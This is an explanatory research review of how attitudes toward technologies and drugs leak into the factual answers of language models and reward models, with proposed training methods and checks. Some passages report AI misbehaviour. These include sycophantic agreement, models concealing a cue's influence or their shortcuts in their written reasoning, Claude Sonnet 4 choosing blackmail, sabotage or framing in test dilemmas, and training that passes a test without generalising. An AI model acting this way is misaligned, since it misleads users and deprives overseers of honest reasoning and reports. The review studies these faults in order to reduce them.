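
None of these studies measured what raters thought of the subject of an answer. The closest evidence is about whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far answers in three collections of human preferences validated a user's claim. The raters in Chatbot Arena are the users, while the crowdworkers in HH-RLHF judged answers as if they had written the requests.

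The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more validating one minus how often it was the less validating one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

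Raters don't generally choose flattery over truth. In all three collections, the most common outcome was a tie, and raters often favoured validation where the user was right. They had a modest preference for agreement on contested factual claims, which most closely resemble disputes about technologies and drugs. The figures for invalid moral claims vary so much that the choice of raters and instructions probably matters a great deal.

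Preference labels can bias a reward model even when each choice is good. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if a dataset contains many valid claims, its labels may reward agreement for the right reason and still create a broad association between agreement and reward. In the nuclear example, this would happen if the accurate answer was also the welcome one in nearly all the training questions. A reward model could then fit the labels by rewarding answers either for being accurate or for being welcome.

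When an AI judge supplies the rewards, its instructions can add a bias separate from any halo effect between its scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rewards from a judge whose instructions stressed qualities such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, the model's rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 points higher than when the instructions played down those qualities. The researchers had selected these qualities because they seemed likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen qualities had effects in both directions.

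*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that people rank pictures with attractive faces higher, that reward models have the same bias, and that training on such preferences makes generated faces more attractive and less varied. This is evidence that a human bias can pass through preference training into a model's output, but not that such a bias causes factual errors, since preferring an attractive face is a matter of taste.

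### Training on facts and testing on politics

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then used them to score political opinions. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on each of four sets of facts, making 12 combinations. GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of opinions, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning opinions had the higher average reward in 11 of the 12 combinations.

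Political statements among the training facts are unlikely to have caused the bias. They made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others, and the bias appeared even though Fulay and colleagues had removed the ones they found.

The bias could also come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning opinions both contained more words such as "not", a reward model could learn to give lower scores to text containing them. Fulay and colleagues tested this by training a much simpler model that used only short sequences of words. Its bias was similar to the reward models' for one set of facts, which a language model had written, but did not clearly match for the other three.

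Left-leaning opinions might also contain more true claims, for example on climate change, which would make part of the difference a legitimate inference. But the differences by topic don't fit this explanation well. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, the left-leaning side led by about 0.07 on climate change and 0.23 on labour unions, where facts settle much less of the disagreement. On the death penalty, the right-leaning side led by 0.15. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) points instead to general differences between left and right in values and ways of thinking, but these would not easily explain the reversal on the death penalty.

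Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested, builds on the valence-assent axis that Lu and colleagues described. Training a reward model on true and false statements may partly teach it to give high scores to whatever the underlying language model already tends to accept. If that model leans left on unions, the reward model would too, even if the training facts had no political content.

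The size of the bias may also depend on how researchers present the opinions. Reward models usually learn from conversations, so a bare opinion is an unusual input. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models scored between 0.417 and 0.585 on a test of utilitarian judgments with one prompt template, and between 0.693 and 0.787 with another.

Fulay and colleagues found that training reward models on facts changed how they scored opinions. Valence leakage would be the reverse, with an attitude changing how a model scores facts. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the positions a model seems to endorse from distortions in its reasoning about checkable claims. A direct test of leakage would be to train reward models on opinions for or against nuclear power, then compare their scores for true and false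 answers about its emissions and costs.

A test for bias in a reward model must compare answers to the same question. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one question doesn't change the predicted preferences. Higher scores for answers to a question about wind power than for answers to a different question about nuclear power would therefore not be evidence of bias.

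### Scores for single words

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, studied which answers reward models score highly when accuracy plays no part. Ten reward models scored every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words with positive associations scored higher. When the question was about the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, so the models were taking account of the question and not just rewarding pleasant words, as they should when judging answers about emissions or costs.

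The scores didn't depend only on suitability, though. After Christian and colleagues adjusted for how positive each word was, more common words had significantly higher scores in five of the ten models for the greatest thing and in eight for the worst. So if a reward model scores an answer lower when a label swap replaces a more familiar drug name with "thalidomide", the cause could be the word's rarity rather than dislike of the drug.

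Some of the models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups. Christian and colleagues think this is probably because such words often appear in answers that raters rejected as harmful. The name of a contested drug could get a low score in the same way. The reward model might then give an accurate answer a lower score because it contains the name, even if every rater was right to reject the harmful answers. But the experiment included no factual questions, so this is a guess.

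### Biases that raters did not supply

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, and it can keep some of that model's leanings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When prompts asked for the best or greatest thing, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The underlying language models differed in the same way before any reward training.

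To rule out differences in the labels, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical labels and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start. With about 77,000 labels, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. About 100,000 labels were enough to make the gap small, but a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after the same number. One pair of reward models from another group still had a large gap after more than 630,000 labels, possibly because their training method preserves more of the original language model.

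These results concern values only. Whether love or freedom is the greatest thing has no correct answer, and preferring one need not affect a judgment about carbon emissions. The results still show that unbiased raters would not guarantee an unbiased reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also isolated features such as length, jargon and vagueness, and found that the preferences of reward models and AI judges conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of evaluations.

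If a reward model favoured false answers that made nuclear power look bad, a developer would need to find out whether the raters were responsible. One way is to train a second reward model on the same labels, starting from a different language model. If only one of the two reward models had the bias, the labels alone could not explain it.

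## How to keep the judgments separate, and how to check

A bias that can come from training text, preference labels or an underlying model is hard to remove at its source. Someone who wants a fair answer about a pesticide can't retrain the model, but they can change how they ask. One way to do this comes from attempts to make people's judgments less biased.

### Rating the parts before the whole

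In 1956 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, saw that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits poorly predicted later success. He replaced them with separate scores on six traits, including punctuality and sociability. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating was also useful if interviewers made it after scoring the traits, and combining it with the scores gave the best predictions.

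Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony later built a method for business decisions on this finding, called the mediating assessments protocol. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) describes it. A company considering buying a competitor, for example, first lists the few factors that matter, such as cost savings and hidden liabilities. Its analysts then rate how strongly the evidence on each factor favours the deal, using only the facts about that factor. Board members go through the ratings one at a time and discuss the deal as a whole only after they have seen them all.

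A venture capital firm that works this way tries to stop an impressive product demonstration from raising its opinion of the managers. Members of the firm believe that some of their decisions improved, but Kahneman and his co-authors admit that measuring the effects will take years. The main evidence for the protocol is therefore research into job interviews.

With a language model, a user could follow the protocol in four steps:

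1. List the properties in advance and write a narrow question about each, such as how many grams of carbon dioxide a nuclear plant emits per kilowatt-hour over its lifetime.
2. Collect the evidence on each property in its own session, following a rule about which sources to use.
3. Give each set of evidence to a fresh session that sees none of the other evidence or answers.
4. Combine the answers at the end.

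Asking an AI judge about each criterion in a separate call had mixed results, and the judge still read the whole text in each call. This method goes further by keeping information about accidents out of the session that estimates emissions.

A model needs a rule for collecting evidence because its bias may also affect what it looks for. In Betley and colleagues' experiments, Claude Fable 5 cited different research papers depending on which company had offered the user a job. Asking for "the five most recent systematic reviews" leaves a model less room to choose evidence selectively than asking for "the best evidence".

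Separating the evidence can also leave out relevant facts. A session for judging whether a thalidomide derivative harms embryos should include information on how the drug works against myeloma, even if it comes from a paper about the drug's benefit. It is better to sort evidence by whether it bears on the question than by which property it describes.

For the final step, Kahneman and his co-authors advise against fixed numerical weights, partly because executives reject them and partly because criteria can interact. With a model, fixed weights have a clear advantage if the user sets them, because the model's attitude to the technology then can't affect the final calculation. If the model writes the verdict freely, the user should at least compare it with the separate ratings.

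### Hiding the name

A model that only has to read a set of measurements may not need to be told what they describe. Hiding the labels made both of Betley and colleagues' coding agents unbiased, but those labels were in a column of a file that could be removed without changing the answers. A technology's identity is usually harder to remove. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that such information can be spread across a whole text, and that language models are good at picking it up from incidental clues. For example, a model will probably recognise "a sleeping pill that a German company sold from 1957 to 1961" as thalidomide, and removing the use, the country and the dates would leave little to judge.

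To check whether the name is really hidden, a user can ask the model to guess it in a separate session. Wrong guesses also matter, because a model that mistakes a nuclear plant for a coal plant will answer using its attitude to coal and facts about coal.

Even when hiding the name works, it withholds useful information. If a model is told that a drug is thalidomide, it can warn about pregnancy even if the trial report covers only relapses. So it makes sense to hide the name when the text contains everything needed for the answer, and to keep it for open questions such as whether a drug is safe. It also helps to ask the question both with and without the name. A large difference between the answers shows that the name matters, but not whether the cause is the model's knowledge or its attitude.

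### Asking the model to be rational

Telling a model to ignore something had little effect in most of the tests by Lee and by Li and Chaturvedi. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tried several other instructions on 12 models released from 2022 to 2024. The models answered 16 questions designed to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much a small sample can show.

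The most successful instruction was a single sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who maximises expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). It increased rational answers by 4.3% on preferences and 3.3% on beliefs, though the increase on beliefs was only borderline significant. Telling the model to think of itself as an ordinary retail investor reduced rational answers about preferences by 3.9%.

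Adding more guidance to the sentence did not help. On three of the preference questions, Bini and colleagues combined it with a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which made no improvement. Combining it with a summary of common human errors and a request to avoid them cut rational answers by about 29% and raised human-like ones by about 20%. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information got in the way. The models may also have imitated the errors in the summary despite the request.

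None of the 16 questions tested the affect heuristic or the halo effect, and the models are old. Still, users should check that a long warning about the affect heuristic helps before relying on it in a prompt. Narrowing the task may work better, since clearer guidance about the analysis reduced the gap between vaccines and alcohol in Yang's experiment.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer when only an irrelevant cue changes. They need many pairs of prompts like those in the food preservative example, where the evidence about allergic reactions stays the same and the shelf life changes. They then penalise the difference between the model's distributions of answers to the two prompts in each pair.

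Training on these pairs alone has an easy but useless solution, because a model that always answers "4" shows no difference at all. The training set should therefore include prompts with a relevant cue, along with the correct answers. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, could be

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{good}}),\; p(\cdot \mid x_{\text{bad}})\big) \;-\; \log p(a^* \mid x_{\text{relevant}})$$

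averaged over the training set. The prompts x_good and x_bad differ only in the irrelevant cue, p is the model's distribution of answers, and D is the distance between two distributions. The last term is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer a* after a relevant cue. The number λ sets how much the irrelevant pairs count.

For numerical answers, a suitable distance is one that Imran and colleagues describe:

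$$D = \frac{1}{2}\int \big(F_{\text{good}}(t) - F_{\text{bad}}(t)\big)^2\, dt$$

Here F(t) is the share of answers at or below t. Suppose that with the good cue, 50% of a model's answers are 3 reactions per 1,000, 30% are 4 and 20% are 5. If the bad cue changes these shares to 20%, 30% and 50%, the distance is 0.09. If it only moves 30% of all answers from 3 to 4, the distance is 0.045, so a smaller shift brings a smaller penalty. The distance also detects a cue that makes the answers more scattered without moving their average, which a simpler comparison of averages would miss.

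A relevant cue for the preservative could be a new trial. Suppose the three original trials had 1,000 people each and found 12 reactions in total, or 4 per 1,000. If a fourth trial with 9,000 people finds 72 reactions, the total becomes 84 among 12,000 people, and the correct estimate rises to 7 per 1,000. Some relevant cues should also be names, because a model that learned to disregard every name would get worse at questions where the name matters. For example, alcohol is more likely than a vaccine to cause throat cancer.

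### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tried a related method on sycophancy in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They used multiple-choice questions to which a user had added a preference for a wrong answer, and trained five Google models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to respond as if the user had stated no preference.

One version works on the model's output. The developer records the model's response to the clean question, then fine-tunes the model to give that response when the user's opinion is present. The other version works on the activations h at each layer l and each piece of text t:

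$$\ell = E_{t,l}\,\big\| h_{t,l}(\text{with cue}) - h_{t,l}(\text{clean}) \big\|^2$$

The comparison covers only the end of the prompt, where the two versions have the same text. The clean activations come from the model as it was before training.

Both versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts without reducing accuracy on ordinary exam questions. Fine-tuning on responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, generally worked less well than fine-tuning on the model's own fresh responses.

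Before training on activations, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B while it read the prompt with the opinion. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying them at one middle layer raised the rate to only 65%. The opinion therefore seems to affect the answer through several layers, which is a reason to doubt that removing one valence direction at one layer would stop valence leakage.

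A developer can easily delete a user's opinion from a prompt, which leaves a clean question for the model to learn from. But in a question about nuclear power, the name itself may trigger the bias, and the question makes no sense without it. The model may therefore give a biased answer even to the version the developer chooses as clean.

Consistency training can also make a fault worse, as Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In the sycophantic models, activation training raised the rate of sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points and output training by 10.0, although the second result was not statistically significant. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the models' answers to clean prompts, which were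 usually good in Irpan and colleagues' models but often already sycophantic in theirs.

Across the methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama, which have had only pretraining, and hardly changed in versions that had already learned to follow instructions. The danger may therefore be smaller for a finished chatbot.

Another fault they studied is closer to valence leakage. They trained models on restaurant reviews in which a mention of the ambiance went with certain ratings, then reversed the link in the test. On average, activation training made errors from this link 9.5 points more common and output training made them 13.2 points less common, but neither effect was consistent enough across 20 runs to be significant. For a contested technology, it is therefore safer to train a model towards an answer that the evidence settles than towards its own answer to a supposedly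 neutral prompt.

### Why one answer can't reveal the bias

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Betley and colleagues point out that this may be a poor way to remove a bias such as value leakage, because the questions often have no single correct answer and nobody can measure the bias from one response.

The same is true of the preservative. An estimate of 3 reactions per 1,000 is reasonable whatever the shelf life, so a grader has no reason to mark it down. Even one answer to each version of the prompt is weak evidence. In the earlier example, the averages differed by 1.2, and the answers to each version had a standard deviation of 1.6. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a single pair would point in the direction of the bias only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. An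 accuracy reward can correct the bias where the true value is known, but for many questions people ask about contested technologies, it isn't.

Imran and colleagues' solution is to reward each answer according to what it does to the group. They worked with sycophancy and similar biases, in which a cue points to a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it. Each response with the cue then earns

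$$r = -(p_{\text{cue}} - p_{\text{clean}})\,(T - p_{\text{cue}})$$

Here p is the share of responses that choose the wrong answer in question, and T is 1 if this response chooses it and 0 if not. Suppose the model chooses it 40% of the time with the cue and 5% of the time without, a difference of 0.35. A response that chooses it gets −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response gets 0.35 × 0.4 = +0.14. When the shares with and without the cue are equal, every response gets zero, including wrong ones.

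Imran and colleagues compared this method with output-level consistency training on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. They trained each model on one kind of cue, a short argument for a wrong answer, and tested it on that cue and five others. Output training worked better on the cue from training. On the other five, the two methods reduced the bias equally in Llama, but only the new method reduced it in GPT-OSS. The new method needed only 64 questions, while output training needed about 2,000, but it used much more computing per question. The test questions were hard, and the models got fewer than a quarter of them right, so some of the changes in their answers were probably due to chance.

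A developer could apply the method to valence leakage by treating "estimates more than 4 reactions" as the behaviour whose rate has to be the same for both shelf lives. Neither shelf life gives an unbiased reference rate, but the formula also works with the average of the two rates as the target.

### Hiding the influence instead of removing it

Output-level consistency training also trains a model to leave the cue out of its responses, because the clean response it learns to reproduce never mentions the cue. Imran and colleagues found that when the cue still changed the answer after training, both models' responses mentioned it much less often than before. The reward based on rates, which leaves the reasoning alone, didn't reduce mentions on average for the five new cues, although GPT-OSS's responses did mention the original cue less.

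A penalty on the reasoning itself can do the same. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Developers should penalise differences between a model's answers, and keep its reasoning as evidence of whether the training worked. If they penalise sentences such as "nuclear power is dangerous, so it is probably expensive too" in the model's reasoning about cost, it might give the same inflated estimate with an explanation that leaves them out. Li and Chaturvedi's DimCheck is different because it deletes such remarks after the judge has written them and doesn't train the judge to stop writing them.

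### Reward models that ignore the name

Developers can use paired prompts to train reward models too. Causal or counterfactual reward modelling tries to make the score depend only on features that actually make an answer better. To do this, the developer changes one other feature, such as the name of the technology, and penalises any change in the reward model's preference between two answers:

$$\text{penalty} = \big[(r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}})_{\text{disliked name}} - (r_{\text{true}} - r_{\text{false}})_{\text{liked name}}\big]^2$$

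The earlier rater who gave agreement a weight of 0.7 scores a true and favourable answer 0.4 below the false one under a disliked name and 2.4 above it under a liked one. A strong enough penalty would force the reward model to learn the same difference for both names. With equal numbers of labels for each name, the reward model would score the true answer 0.66 higher under either name, the same as with raters of opposite attitudes.

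*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested a simpler version of the idea by training reward models on extra pairs in which the worse answer had an exaggerated feature, such as jargon or vagueness. The models' preferences then conflicted with those of most people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The improvement was partial, and it concerned style rather than whether a subject is seen as good or bad.

Another approach is to reward each property separately. One reward model scores accuracy, another scores clarity, and the developer takes a weighted sum of the scores. This makes it easier to see when a pleasant tone has made up for a false claim. The developer can also give no reward to an answer that gets a key fact wrong, much as Kahneman and his co-authors recommend assessing make-or-break properties first.

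But separate scores are only as independent as the labels used to train them. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment marked off-topic answers as factually wrong even though they had a separate box for factual errors. An accuracy reward model trained on their labels would learn the same mistake. It would be better to have one group of raters check only the facts against a reference text, with the technology's name removed where possible, and a different group rate the style.

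### Training that only improves the test

A model can also learn to pass a test for leakage without becoming less biased elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report a similar result for a different fault. In fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which it behaved well, but this reduced the bad behaviour from 22% to only 15%. When the training responses also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data reduced it to about 1%.

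Training on near-copies of the test did not improve the model's results on separate automated audits. A different dataset, about one twenty-eighth the size, did as well on the test and better on a broader assessment. In it, the model advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, situations quite unlike those in the test. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

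For valence leakage, this suggests that training on thousands of prompts about shelf life and allergies might teach a model only about those topics. It could help to add conversations in which a user asks whether a pesticide's bad reputation is a reason to expect more residue on fruit, and the model explains when reputation is evidence and when it isn't. Nobody knows whether the result carries over from ethics to factual estimates, so the developer would have to test it.

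### A checking procedure

Developers can use the same checks after training and for methods that leave the model unchanged, such as hiding the name. The checks should cover about 40 technologies, drugs and policies not in the training set, including some to which the model has a positive attitude and some to which it has a negative one. It is best to also leave a whole category out of training, for example by training on drugs and technologies and testing on policies. The pass marks in the table are illustrative, and a developer should choose stricter ones for medical advice than for a shopping assistant.

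| Check | What to measure | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad cues that are irrelevant | Average leakage, as a percentage of the correct value | 95% interval entirely between −5% and +5% |
| Relevant cues | Rise in the estimate when the correct answer goes from 4 to 7 | Between 2.4 and 3.6 |
| Accuracy | Average error on questions with known answers | No more than 2% larger than before, for both welcome and unwelcome answers |
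| False balance | Slope of the estimates against the true values | Between 0.9 and 1.1 |
| Refusals | Share of "I don't know" answers for liked and disliked technologies | Difference of less than 2 percentage points |
| Disclosure | Share of answers changed by a cue in which the reasoning mentions it | No lower than before |

The pass mark for irrelevant cues applies to the whole interval because a small study can easily miss a bias. If leakage varies between the 40 technologies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the interval extends about 3.1 points on either side of the average. A model with an average leakage of 1% passes, with an interval from −2.1% to 4.1%. A model averaging 3% has an interval from −0.1% to 6.1%. Its leakage isn't statistically significant, but it still fails because its true average leakage could be above 5%.

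An average near zero can also hide leakage that goes in opposite directions for different technologies. The developer should check the technologies with the largest differences by collecting new answers for them, since a few differences will be large by chance.

Accuracy needs its own check because a model can be consistently wrong, as Africa and Mani's sycophantic models were. Welcome and unwelcome answers need separate figures, for the same reason as with raters.

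False balance means treating two things as roughly equal when the evidence shows that they are not. A model that has learned to treat liked and disliked technologies alike might start to describe everything as moderately risky and moderately useful. To detect this, the developer can ask about a property that varies widely, such as emissions, and fit the line

$$\log(\text{estimate}) = a + b\,\log(\text{true value})$$

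If the slope b is 1, the model's estimates keep the true proportions. Suppose one power source emits 10 grams per kilowatt-hour and another emits 1,000, but the model estimates 30 and 300. A hundredfold difference has become tenfold, so b is 0.5. A model that knows little will also give middling estimates, so the developer should compare b with its value before training.

Some kinds of false balance won't show up in the numbers, so the developer should also ask the model about settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, and count how often it presents them as open.

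Finally, someone who hasn't seen the training data should look for leakage in ordinary use. They might paste in an angry article about a pesticide and ask for a summary of an unrelated trial, or have an agent analyse the same data under two names. If a developer keeps adjusting the training until the model passes a check, that check becomes part of the training, so some technologies and kinds of task are best kept for a single final test.
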